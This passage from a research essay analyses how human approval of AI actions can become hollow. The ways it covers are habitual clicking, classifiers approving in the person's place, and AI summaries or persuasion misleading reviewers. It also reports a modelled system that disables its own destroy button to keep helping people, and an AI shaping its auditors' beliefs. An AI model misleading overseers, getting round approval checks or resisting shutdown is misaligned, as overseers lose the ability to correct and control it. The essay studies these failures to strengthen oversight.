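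*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from axioms and takes the model of human behaviour as given. It also works out when a system would ask for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By the paper's formula, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.891 if the system obeys the first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The system will therefore tend to ask once.

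Increasing people's power can conflict with shutdown instructability. Heitzig and Potham consider a system that can enable or disable its pause and destroy buttons. For most settings of the model, it enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. An obedient system in Carey and Everitt's sense would have to let people destroy it. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals, and that a convenient but wrong model of people could lead to wishful thinking.

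Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare this measure with an older one called empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions could carry into future states. They connect the two by a chain of inequalities:

a floor that rises with W ≤ information that events give about the person's goal ≤ information that flows from the person's actions to events ≤ empowerment

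Only the low end of the chain guarantees that people get what they want. Suppose one button makes tea and another makes coffee, and somebody secretly swaps the wires. The buttons still carry 1 bit of information, and you can still tell from the drink which one the person wanted, but the person always gets the wrong drink.

The second inequality depends on the person making the choice. In the proof, the goal can affect events only through the person's actions, because the robot's policy doesn't depend on the goal. Suppose the robot had instead learned the person's tastes from old orders and served the drink without waiting. The inequality would then fail, because the drink would reveal the goal while the person's actions carried no information about it.

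Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring how much power people retain by using interaction logs to compare how often people reach their goals with how often they would reach them by chance. This would be a useful check on whether people get what they want. But it can't show whether they are making the choices, because a robot that correctly guessed what people wanted and never consulted them would do just as well.

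### Necessary links and outside correction

None of these definitions specifies what happens if the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use this question to classify the person's role in a decision process. The role is constitutive if the process can't produce an effective output without the person's contribution, and corrective if the process produces outputs by default but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

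A coding agent has a gate if it waits for approval of each command, and a switch if it runs commands unless somebody interrupts. Someone who wrote a standing rule last month has what Baum and Laux call an anticipatory corrective role, because that person limited in advance what the system may do. They distinguish this role from watching in real time and from reviewing logs afterwards. Only a person who can step in before a particular command takes effect can become necessary for that command's outcome.

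In shutdown instructability, whether the person's control is a gate or a switch determines how their silence counts. With a gate, a person who has fallen asleep approves nothing, so H = 0 and vigilance holds automatically. With a switch, the system keeps running while the person sleeps, so H = 1 and vigilance fails as soon as something goes wrong. Vigilance can still fail with a gate if the person is awake but approves everything without reading it.

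Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared for the task and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce risks substantially. By this definition, someone who must click "approve" every time but never exercises judgement is a necessary link but not an overseer. They treat oversight as a corrective role even when the same person also gives the required approval, and they warn that combining the two roles makes it harder to keep a critical distance.

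Their classification suggests removing the person and checking whether outputs continue. This test would detect a classifier that had started issuing approvals unnoticed, but not a system that waits for the person to press "continue" and then records the classifier's verdict. In the second system, the person is necessary for an output but has no influence on what it is, which only changing the person's answer would reveal.

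Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement without the machine. A radiologist who looks at a scan after an AI system has flagged it usually could, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay could not. They treat this as a matter of degree and leave measuring it to empirical work. This criterion addresses influence that vigilance does not cover, since a person who sees a command only through the AI system's summary may be perfectly vigilant relative to that summary.

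### What each definition takes for granted

| Definition | What stands for the person's choice | Assumed source | What an experimenter could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown instructability | The request, H | Any fixed rule that uses what the person observes | Set H to 0 and see whether the system stops |
| Non-obstruction | The request, H | A rule that can change along with the person's values | Change what the person wants and see whether they still do at least as well as under a shutdown |
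| Modified-action process | Part of the override function, P_A | A person, a program or a fault | Change the consequences of overriding and see whether the overrides change |
| Human power | The person's actions | A supplied model of what people do for each goal | Assign people goals at random and count how often they reach them |
| Constitutive or corrective role | The person's contribution | A human, by definition | Take the person away and see whether outputs continue |

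Most of these checks examine what happens after the person's choice, so they can succeed even if the modeller has named the wrong variable as that choice. For example, an auditor might mistake the recorded command for the person's request. The auditor could repeatedly set the command to 0 and see the system stop each time, but still not know who normally sets the command.

The check for non-obstruction comes closest to testing the source, because it starts from a change in what the person wants. To make it a direct test, an experimenter would also record whether H follows that change. This would complement the adaptation test, which keeps the goal fixed and changes the consequences. A classifier trained on a person's old answers might pass the adaptation test if its developers retrained it for the new consequences, but it couldn't follow a change of mind that the person hadn't yet expressed.

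## What goes wrong when an AI component stands between the person and the recorded command?

An AI component can take over or shape a person's decision while the log of recorded commands looks the same. It can ask for approval so often that the person stops reading, issue the command in the person's place, or determine what the person knows about a proposal. These problems need different remedies, so an auditor has to tell them apart.

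### Four arrangements with the same log

The following is a constructed example with invented numbers. An AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An attentive reviewer approves all 900 benign actions and rejects 90 of the harmful ones. There are four ways to connect a reviewer to the machine that runs the actions:

- Direct approval: her verdict is the recorded command. The 10 harmful actions that she misses run, which is 1% of all proposals.
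- Habitual approval: her verdict is still the command, but she has stopped reading and approves everything. All 100 harmful actions run, or 10%.
- Predicted approval: a program that predicts the attentive reviewer's verdict issues the command, and it always predicts approval. Again, 10% of proposals are harmful actions that run.
- Summarised approval: her verdict is the command and she reads attentively, but she sees only an AI system's summary, which presents 80 of the harmful actions as benign. She approves those 80 and misses 2 of the other 20, so 82 harmful actions run, or 8.2%.

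All four arrangements meet the requirement that "nothing runs without a recorded approval", so checking that requirement doesn't reveal the problem. Neither does measuring the predictor's accuracy. The predictor approves all 1,000 proposals and the attentive reviewer approves 910, so they agree on 91%. The other 90 are all harmful actions that she would have stopped.

An auditor can learn more from two experiments than from the log. The verdict test sets the reviewer's verdict from outside and checks whether this changes what runs. The adaptation test checks, as before, whether her rule responds to changed consequences. Suppose each benign action that runs gains 1 and each harmful one loses 20. The auditor then permanently raises the loss to 100 and tells the reviewer. Direct approval was worth 900 − 10 × 20 = 700, but is now worth 900 − 10 × 100 = −100. An attentive reviewer who can't spot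 the last 10 harmful actions should therefore reject everything, which is worth 0.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run, as a share of all proposals | Does setting her verdict change what runs? | Does her rule adapt to the higher loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct approval | 1% | yes | yes |
| Habitual approval | 10% | yes | no |
| Predicted approval | 10% | no | only while she believes that her verdict counts |
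| Summarised approval | 8.2% | yes | yes |

In this example, the habitual approver fails the adaptation test because she keeps clicking without reading after the loss rises. She would pass if she started reading again.

### A reviewer who knows that she is bypassed

Under predicted approval, the reviewer's behaviour in the adaptation test depends on what she knows. If nobody has told her about the program, she keeps reading the proposals and becomes stricter when the loss rises. If she knows about it, a higher loss gives her no reason to become stricter, because the same 100 harmful actions run whatever rule she follows. Under the tie-breaking assumption, her rule therefore stays the same, and without a terminal edge Algorithm 2 labels her verdict a chance node.

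If the auditor also checks the purpose condition, the reviewer who doesn't know should lose the label too, because she responds even though her verdict has no effects.

The chance label is correct, because she isn't deciding what runs. But an auditor who ran only the adaptation test might conclude that she was careless and replace her, even though the fault is in the connection between her verdict and the machine. If an engineer restored the connection and told her, she would start adapting again. So it makes sense to run the verdict test first.

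A better predictor would reduce the harm without giving her back control. If the program predicted her verdicts perfectly, only 10 harmful actions would run, and the log would be identical to the one from direct approval. But like the classifier trained on a person's old requests, the program wouldn't change its verdicts if she changed her mind.

If developers regularly retrain the predictor on her verdicts, as with the recommender discussed earlier, those verdicts affect later commands. Changing one verdict still doesn't change which command runs in that case, but a lasting change in her rule would eventually change which commands run. She then has a reason to adapt her rule, although her role is more like training a deputy than approving actions.

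### Why information needs its own condition

Summarised approval passes both tests, yet with a loss of 20 it is worth 900 − 82 × 20 = −740, which is worse than running nothing. The reviewer adapts to the consequences as she understands them, but the summary has misled her. She doesn't notice the problem because she believes that about 1% of the proposals that look benign to her are harmful (10 of 910), when the true figure is about 8% (82 of 982). If she knew the true figure, she would reject everything whenever the loss was above 11.

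A definition of control therefore needs a separate condition on what the reviewer knows. One way to measure this is to swap a benign action for a harmful one and see how often her verdict changes from approval to rejection. It changes in 90% of swaps under direct approval but only 18% under summarised approval. Showing her the actions instead of summaries would bring the rate back to 90%. The habitual approver's rate would stay at zero even if she saw the actions, so the comparison distinguishes poor information from poor attention.

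Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reach a similar conclusion from research on human oversight in fields such as medicine and aviation. They argue that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the causal influence to act. The verdict test checks for this influence, but neither test checks for understanding. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to do so. The bypassed reviewer is in that position if her name is on the log.

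### How often do people approve without looking?

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. The attentive reviewer in the constructed example approves 91% of proposals, and if only 3% of Claude Code's proposals deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, the same rate as its users. The dangerous command that Anthropic planted among ordinary prompts is better evidence, because every tester should have rejected it and only 13.6% did. In the constructed example, a reviewer with that detection rate would let harmful actions run in 8.6% of cases, nearly as often as one who approved everything.

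The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This could be fatigue, or a fairly reasonable inference from 50 harmless prompts that the next one would be harmless too. It could also be a selection effect, if testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

People seem to think harder about plans than about requests for permission. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for permission. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily prevent harm, since the user may just want the work done differently. But the gap suggests that many users are willing to make decisions when they are asked about their goals before the work starts.

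Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reviewing the code can't reveal everything an agent did. For example, a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

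This survey doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness, since people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. "At least one type of action" is also an easy threshold to meet, and some actions may not need close review. The respondents were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, rushed answers and other problems. Still, they asked the same people about both kinds of review, so the gap between the two kinds doesn't come from comparing careful developers with careless ones.

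These habits also affect any program that learns from people's approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than preference or growing trust. A predictor trained on the habitual approver's decisions would let every harmful action run, and its developers could truthfully report that it agreed with her 100% of the time.

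Many people stop answering permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start without the checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had automatic approval. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval ends badly, but they suggest that people accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

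### Deference to AI advice

A person can also examine a case, reach the right judgement, and then abandon it because an AI system advises otherwise. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

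In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the error rate may not resemble that of a real product.

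More recent studies give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved their estimates across an important threshold (25%) in 67 of 560 assessments. Correct advice fixed a mistake in 29 of these cases, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change this 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

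*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, so a designer who worries only about deference may overlook the larger problem.

These results differ from those of the mammogram study partly because the denominators differ. Dratsch and colleagues' figures cover only the mammograms with wrong suggestions, while the 7% and apparently the 9% are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right. Similarly, the habitual approver in the constructed example is wrong about every harmful action but only 10% of all proposals. To estimate what happens when an AI system misjudges an action, we need the rate among cases with wrong advice.

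Training may not be enough to prevent deference to AI. In a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted it, and those who saw flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

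AI advice also improves many decisions. In the study *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models significantly improved the performance of less-experienced physicians, although specialists did not improve. Biased outputs from the models sharply reduced the gain. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely and wrong support pushed accuracy below the level without AI. (The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.)

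The size of the benefit also depends on how people work with the system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. A later trial with a different kind of task found a modest improvement. Other work suggests larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or the system is part of a collaborative process.

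In most of these studies, the person has the final say, so the verdict test would probably raise no concern, but how much of the judgement comes from the person varies. Less-experienced physicians gain the most from good advice, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong advice. If the AI system's advice is usually right, following it may be their best available policy. But then they provide little protection against its mistakes, so a control requirement that relies on them as an independent check will fail when that check is needed.

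### Programs that approve in the person's place

The closest real counterpart to predicted approval is the classifier in Claude Code, although it is far better than a program that always approves. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project. A fast filter screens all other actions, and a slower check reasons about those it flags. The classifier considers both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it.

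The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. At the measured rates, the classifier would let 17 harmful actions run in the constructed example and block about 4 benign ones. Harm would occur in 1.7% of cases, much less often than under habitual or summarised approval and only slightly more often than under direct approval.

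In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Approving a similar action once isn't general permission either. A user who saw the prompt would know immediately whether they wanted the action, but a program that predicts their answer has to infer it from what they said about something else.

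In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they blocked only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have added almost nothing to safety, raising the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Data from actual use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

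The results do not show that the classifier is better than a careful person. Anthropic says that someone who reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off switching to it, and that it shouldn't simply replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. But careful review seems to be uncommon, and automatic review is spreading. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans.

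The change matters for human control even if fewer harmful actions run. When the classifier decides, the user gives no verdict on an ordinary action, so the verdict test has nothing to set. The user can still interrupt the agent, write rules or switch the mode off, which makes their role corrective instead of constitutive in Baum and Laux's terms. This arrangement doesn't meet a requirement that the user approve each action. It could still meet a requirement that the user be able to stop the agent, but an auditor would have to test whether the user notices in time.

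The same test needs care even when the person does give a verdict. When the person refuses a command, coding agents generally look for another way to complete the task. The person often wants this, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that it can feel like overreach if they objected to the action's purpose and not just the particular command. An auditor should therefore check whether a refusal stops both the command and the outcome the person objected to.

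### When an AI system determines what the person knows

The simplest failure of information is an uninformative approval prompt, which involves no deception. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports, 31 of which involve such a prompt. These prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files, and even an expert may be unable to work out those effects in the time available. The reviewer's decision then controls whether the command runs, but she has little basis for making it.

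*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for an AI system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A human reviewer normally reads what an AI agent has written, but the designers of Claude Code's classifier remove the agent's own explanations from the record before the classifier reads it, so that those explanations can't lead to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on a test set.

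An AI system that argued for a particular answer might sway such a reviewer. The best recent evidence on how persuasive AI systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. The researchers compared each change in agreement with that of a control group that chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

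| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Additional shift from AI (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had time to prepare, and had strong incentives, with a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, the 43 who returned could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

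The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

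Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This weakness makes summarised approval dangerous, because the reviewer can't tell a false summary from a true one and so has no reason to look further.

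AI persuasion affected actions as well as opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the experiments on attitudes, AI's effect among participants who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection for approvals, because a reviewer usually answers within seconds or minutes of reading the argument and the action may be irreversible.

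It is unclear how well these findings apply to approvals. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys who discussed policies or charity with a stranger, whereas whether to approve a command is a narrower question whose answer a reviewer can sometimes check. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but they did not test this. Their results suggest limiting how much an agent may write in support of its own proposal. But a limit could backfire if the agent left out the details the reviewer needed most. Both effects would need testing with actual reviewers, by measuring how many harmful proposals they reject as well as how many they approve.

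### Which step counts as the decision in law?

European law also has to determine who or what makes a decision when a machine's output comes before a person's. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented.

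The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A woman who could not get a loan asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (case C-634/21) that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the agency could avoid the rules for automated decisions and the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

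The lender can still be deciding in the causal sense. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain score passes both tests from the constructed example. Setting its verdict changes whether the applicant gets the loan, and the lender would presumably raise the threshold if defaults became more expensive. The Court was concerned with how much the outcome depended on the score. One could measure that by changing only the score on otherwise identical applications and counting how many verdicts change. The ruling sets no percentage of changed verdicts above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score.

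Strong dependence alone doesn't show that the information is bad. Under summarised approval, the reviewer's verdict matches the summary in 998 of 1,000 cases. She approves every action described as benign and rejects 18 of the 20 described as harmful. If the summaries were completely accurate, her verdict would still match them in 990 cases, but harmful actions would run in only 1% of cases instead of 8.2%. The SCHUFA criterion would probably give the same result for both kinds of summary if they concerned people's loans. That makes sense for deciding who owes an explanation, but an auditor who wants to prevent harm must also check whether the summaries are true.

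Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, once the Act's duties for such systems apply. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Baum and Laux argue that this differs from what Article 22 of the GDPR demands. Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a person to be a necessary link in the decision, while Article 14 requires someone who can actually correct the system.

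The difference matters for a person who signs everything. Habitual approval would satisfy the common reading of Article 22, taken literally, because even a routine sign-off is a necessary link. It would still fall well short of the oversight that Article 14 describes. Predicted approval would not satisfy even this literal reading if the verdicts significantly affected people, because no person contributes to them.

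Of these rules, Article 14 comes closest to setting a condition on what the reviewer knows, because it requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output and understand its limits. But it still allows summarised approval. A reviewer may know that a system's summaries are sometimes wrong and have a working override button, yet still be unable to tell which of today's summaries are false.

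## How can a safety specification fix and check which nodes are human decisions?

Article 14 leaves inspectors and courts to judge whether a person can really oversee a system. Some AI safety researchers want developers to provide a mathematical guarantee instead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how three components could produce one:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
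- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, using the world model's variables.
- The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The strongest evidence is a formal proof, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the modeller is unsure, the model should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

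The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs, and it now concentrates on cybersecurity. The label "human decision" is one of the assumptions around a specification, and Ammann expects trust to rest on specifications and such assumptions as AI agents take over the proving.

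### A valid proof about the wrong variable

In the approval case, the recorded command C copies the person's answer H, and the machine executes the proposed action A only if C is "yes". Suppose the specification is that nothing runs unless H is "yes". The model meets this specification because if something runs, then C is "yes" by the equation for what the machine executes, and H is also "yes" because C copies H.

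Neither step depends on H coming from a person. If the modeller mistakenly gives the name H to the output of a program that predicts the person's answers, every step is still correct and the verifier accepts the proof. But the proof establishes only that nothing runs without the program's consent. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs. Here the system passes verification, but validation fails because the specification requires the program's consent instead of the person's.

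Mislabelling which nodes are human decisions differs from an ordinary error in the world model, because a mislabelled model can still predict every event perfectly. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 37% when ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000. This bound doesn't account for mislabelling, since ε can be zero while the person controls nothing. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns for other reasons that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a world model's safety.

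A developer might train a neural network to recognise human decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use such networks to connect human concepts to physical states, but they warn that a measure that tracks a concept well in normal use can stop tracking it when a capable system optimises for the measure. For example, a network trained on logs in which people did all the clicking might learn to recognise clicks instead of decisions. An AI system optimising for approval could then obtain it by producing the clicks itself.

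### Identity comes from outside the graph

The adaptation test doesn't solve this problem either. Kenton and colleagues' method finds decisions and groups them by agent, but its output doesn't show whether an agent is a person or a program. Suppose an AI reviewer pursues the same outcome as the user and becomes stricter when it learns that the backups are off. Its verdict has the same arrows and terminal edge as an attentive person's, so any rule that uses only the graph must treat the two alike. The definition that Jørgensen and colleagues use also doesn't distinguish a person from a program.

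Somebody therefore has to supply the identity separately. Gaube and colleagues hold that human oversight doesn't arise incidentally and that an organisation has to designate particular people for it. The record of that designation names a person rather than a variable, so an auditor still has to match the person to a variable in the model.

One way to check whether a variable H records a human's decisions is a verdict test with a known person. The auditor sits beside the named approver and has her answer 20 harmless proposals by tossing a coin. If H follows all 20 tosses, it almost certainly carries her answers. A program that can't see the coin would match them all with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, however well it predicts her usual behaviour.

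The coin test shows that her answers can reach the variable, but on other days something else might set it. For example, she might let an AI agent click for her. The connection therefore also needs protection between tests.

### Ways to fix the label

A specification can fix the human decision node in several ways, which catch different errors:

| Way to fix the label | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
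| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a physical interface | A device that AI components can't operate, and a record of who uses it | Programs that issue the command, and altered messages | Approval without reading, and misleading information |
| Require the adaptation test in the world model | Mechanism variables, and evidence that the real person behaves as modelled | Fixed filters and defaults | AI reviewers that adapt |
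| Require a valid abstraction | A detailed model of the route from person to machine, and a fixed translation | A node that mixes the person's answer with other sources of approval | A translation that starts from the wrong variable |
| Restrict how AI components affect the person's information | A complete list of the channels between them | Summaries and arguments written by AI | Inattention, and proposals that are hard to understand in themselves |
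| Set conditions for effective oversight | Measurements on people | Approvers who are powerless, uninformed, exhausted or unmotivated | Which variable carries the decision |
| Require the property for every plausible node | A list of candidates | Mistakes in choosing between the candidates | A node that nobody listed |

A physical interface is the easiest of these to check. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials as an achievable near-term project. They also describe sensors that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. If the machine acted only on messages signed by such a device, a program elsewhere in the system couldn't approve anything, though the person holding the device could still approve every request without reading it.

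Requiring the adaptation test to hold inside the world model only checks what the modeller assumed. The modeller draws an arrow from the outcome's mechanism to the person's rule, and the verifier then finds that arrow. Only an experiment can show that the real person adapts. Drawing the arrow is still useful, because the verifier then has to consider how the person's behaviour might change. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may stop being a good guide to the car's safety if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

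Requiring the simple model to be a valid abstraction of the detailed one can reveal a subtler mistake. Suppose the modeller draws one node, "approval", for a system that accepts either the person's click or a classifier's verdict. If the translation maps "the person clicks no" to "approval is no", the simple model predicts that the action won't run. In the detailed model, the classifier can still approve the action, so the abstraction is invalid. This check works only if the author fixes the translation beforehand, because a model that starts from the recorded command is also a valid abstraction. For a prohibition, the simple model must include everything that could really happen, but it may include other possibilities too. If none of the possibilities it includes breaks the rule, the real system won't break it either.

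Dalrymple and colleagues mention limiting an AI system's influence by requiring that it have no incentive to affect any part of the outside world. That is too strict here, because a proposal is meant to influence the person who reads it. It is also circular, because incentive analysis takes the decision labels as input. The specification can avoid this circularity by instead requiring that the AI system affect the approver only through the proposed action, which a fixed program then displays. Checking this requires the graph's arrows but not the decision labels.

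An author who can't decide between several readings of "approval" can require the property under all of them. This works well for a prohibition. "Nothing runs unless the person clicked" implies "nothing runs unless the person clicked or had set a standing rule", so requiring both is no harder than requiring the first. But the readings can conflict if the specification also requires everything the person approves to run. If a standing rule permits a command and the person hasn't clicked, the command must run under the broad reading and must not run under the narrow one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search for cases where two candidate specifications differ. The people who need the system could then settle those cases before anyone starts a proof.

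### Four conditions on the person

The conditions for effective oversight come from Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They claim that an overseer is effective if and only if four things are true. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain them in plain terms:

- Causal power: the overseer has the means to intervene.
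- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise risks and reduce them.
- Self-control: she is in charge of her own behaviour, and not, for example, exhausted or drunk.
- Fitting intentions: she is motivated to do the job properly.

The verdict test measures causal power, and swapping a benign action for a harmful one tests whether her knowledge affects her answers. An adaptation test can fail because any of the four is missing, so it can detect that something is missing but can't identify which of the four it is.

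Sterz and colleagues add that the required level of knowledge or power depends on the context, which makes the "if and only if" less informative than it looks. Someone who catches 90% of harmful commands may provide effective oversight for a hobby project but not for a power station, so whoever writes a specification has to set these levels.

Workload can undermine several conditions at once. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and explored participants' experiences, not error rates, but they suggest that a specification should limit how much one person has to check.

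Asking overseers whether they feel in control is easier than testing them, and their answers are somewhat informative. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a program has bypassed her would report full control, so a questionnaire can't replace the verdict test.

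### A specification for the approval case

A specification can combine the strengths of several of these approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to contain causal and counterfactual queries, so a specification can use the "do" notation. Let I be what the approver sees, M the signed message her device sends, X what the machine executes, and Y the outcome. Let π be the AI system's policy, and Π the set of all policies it might have.

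1. Identity. H is the answer that the named approver gives on her own device to this proposal. Silence counts as "no", and a standing rule doesn't count as an answer.
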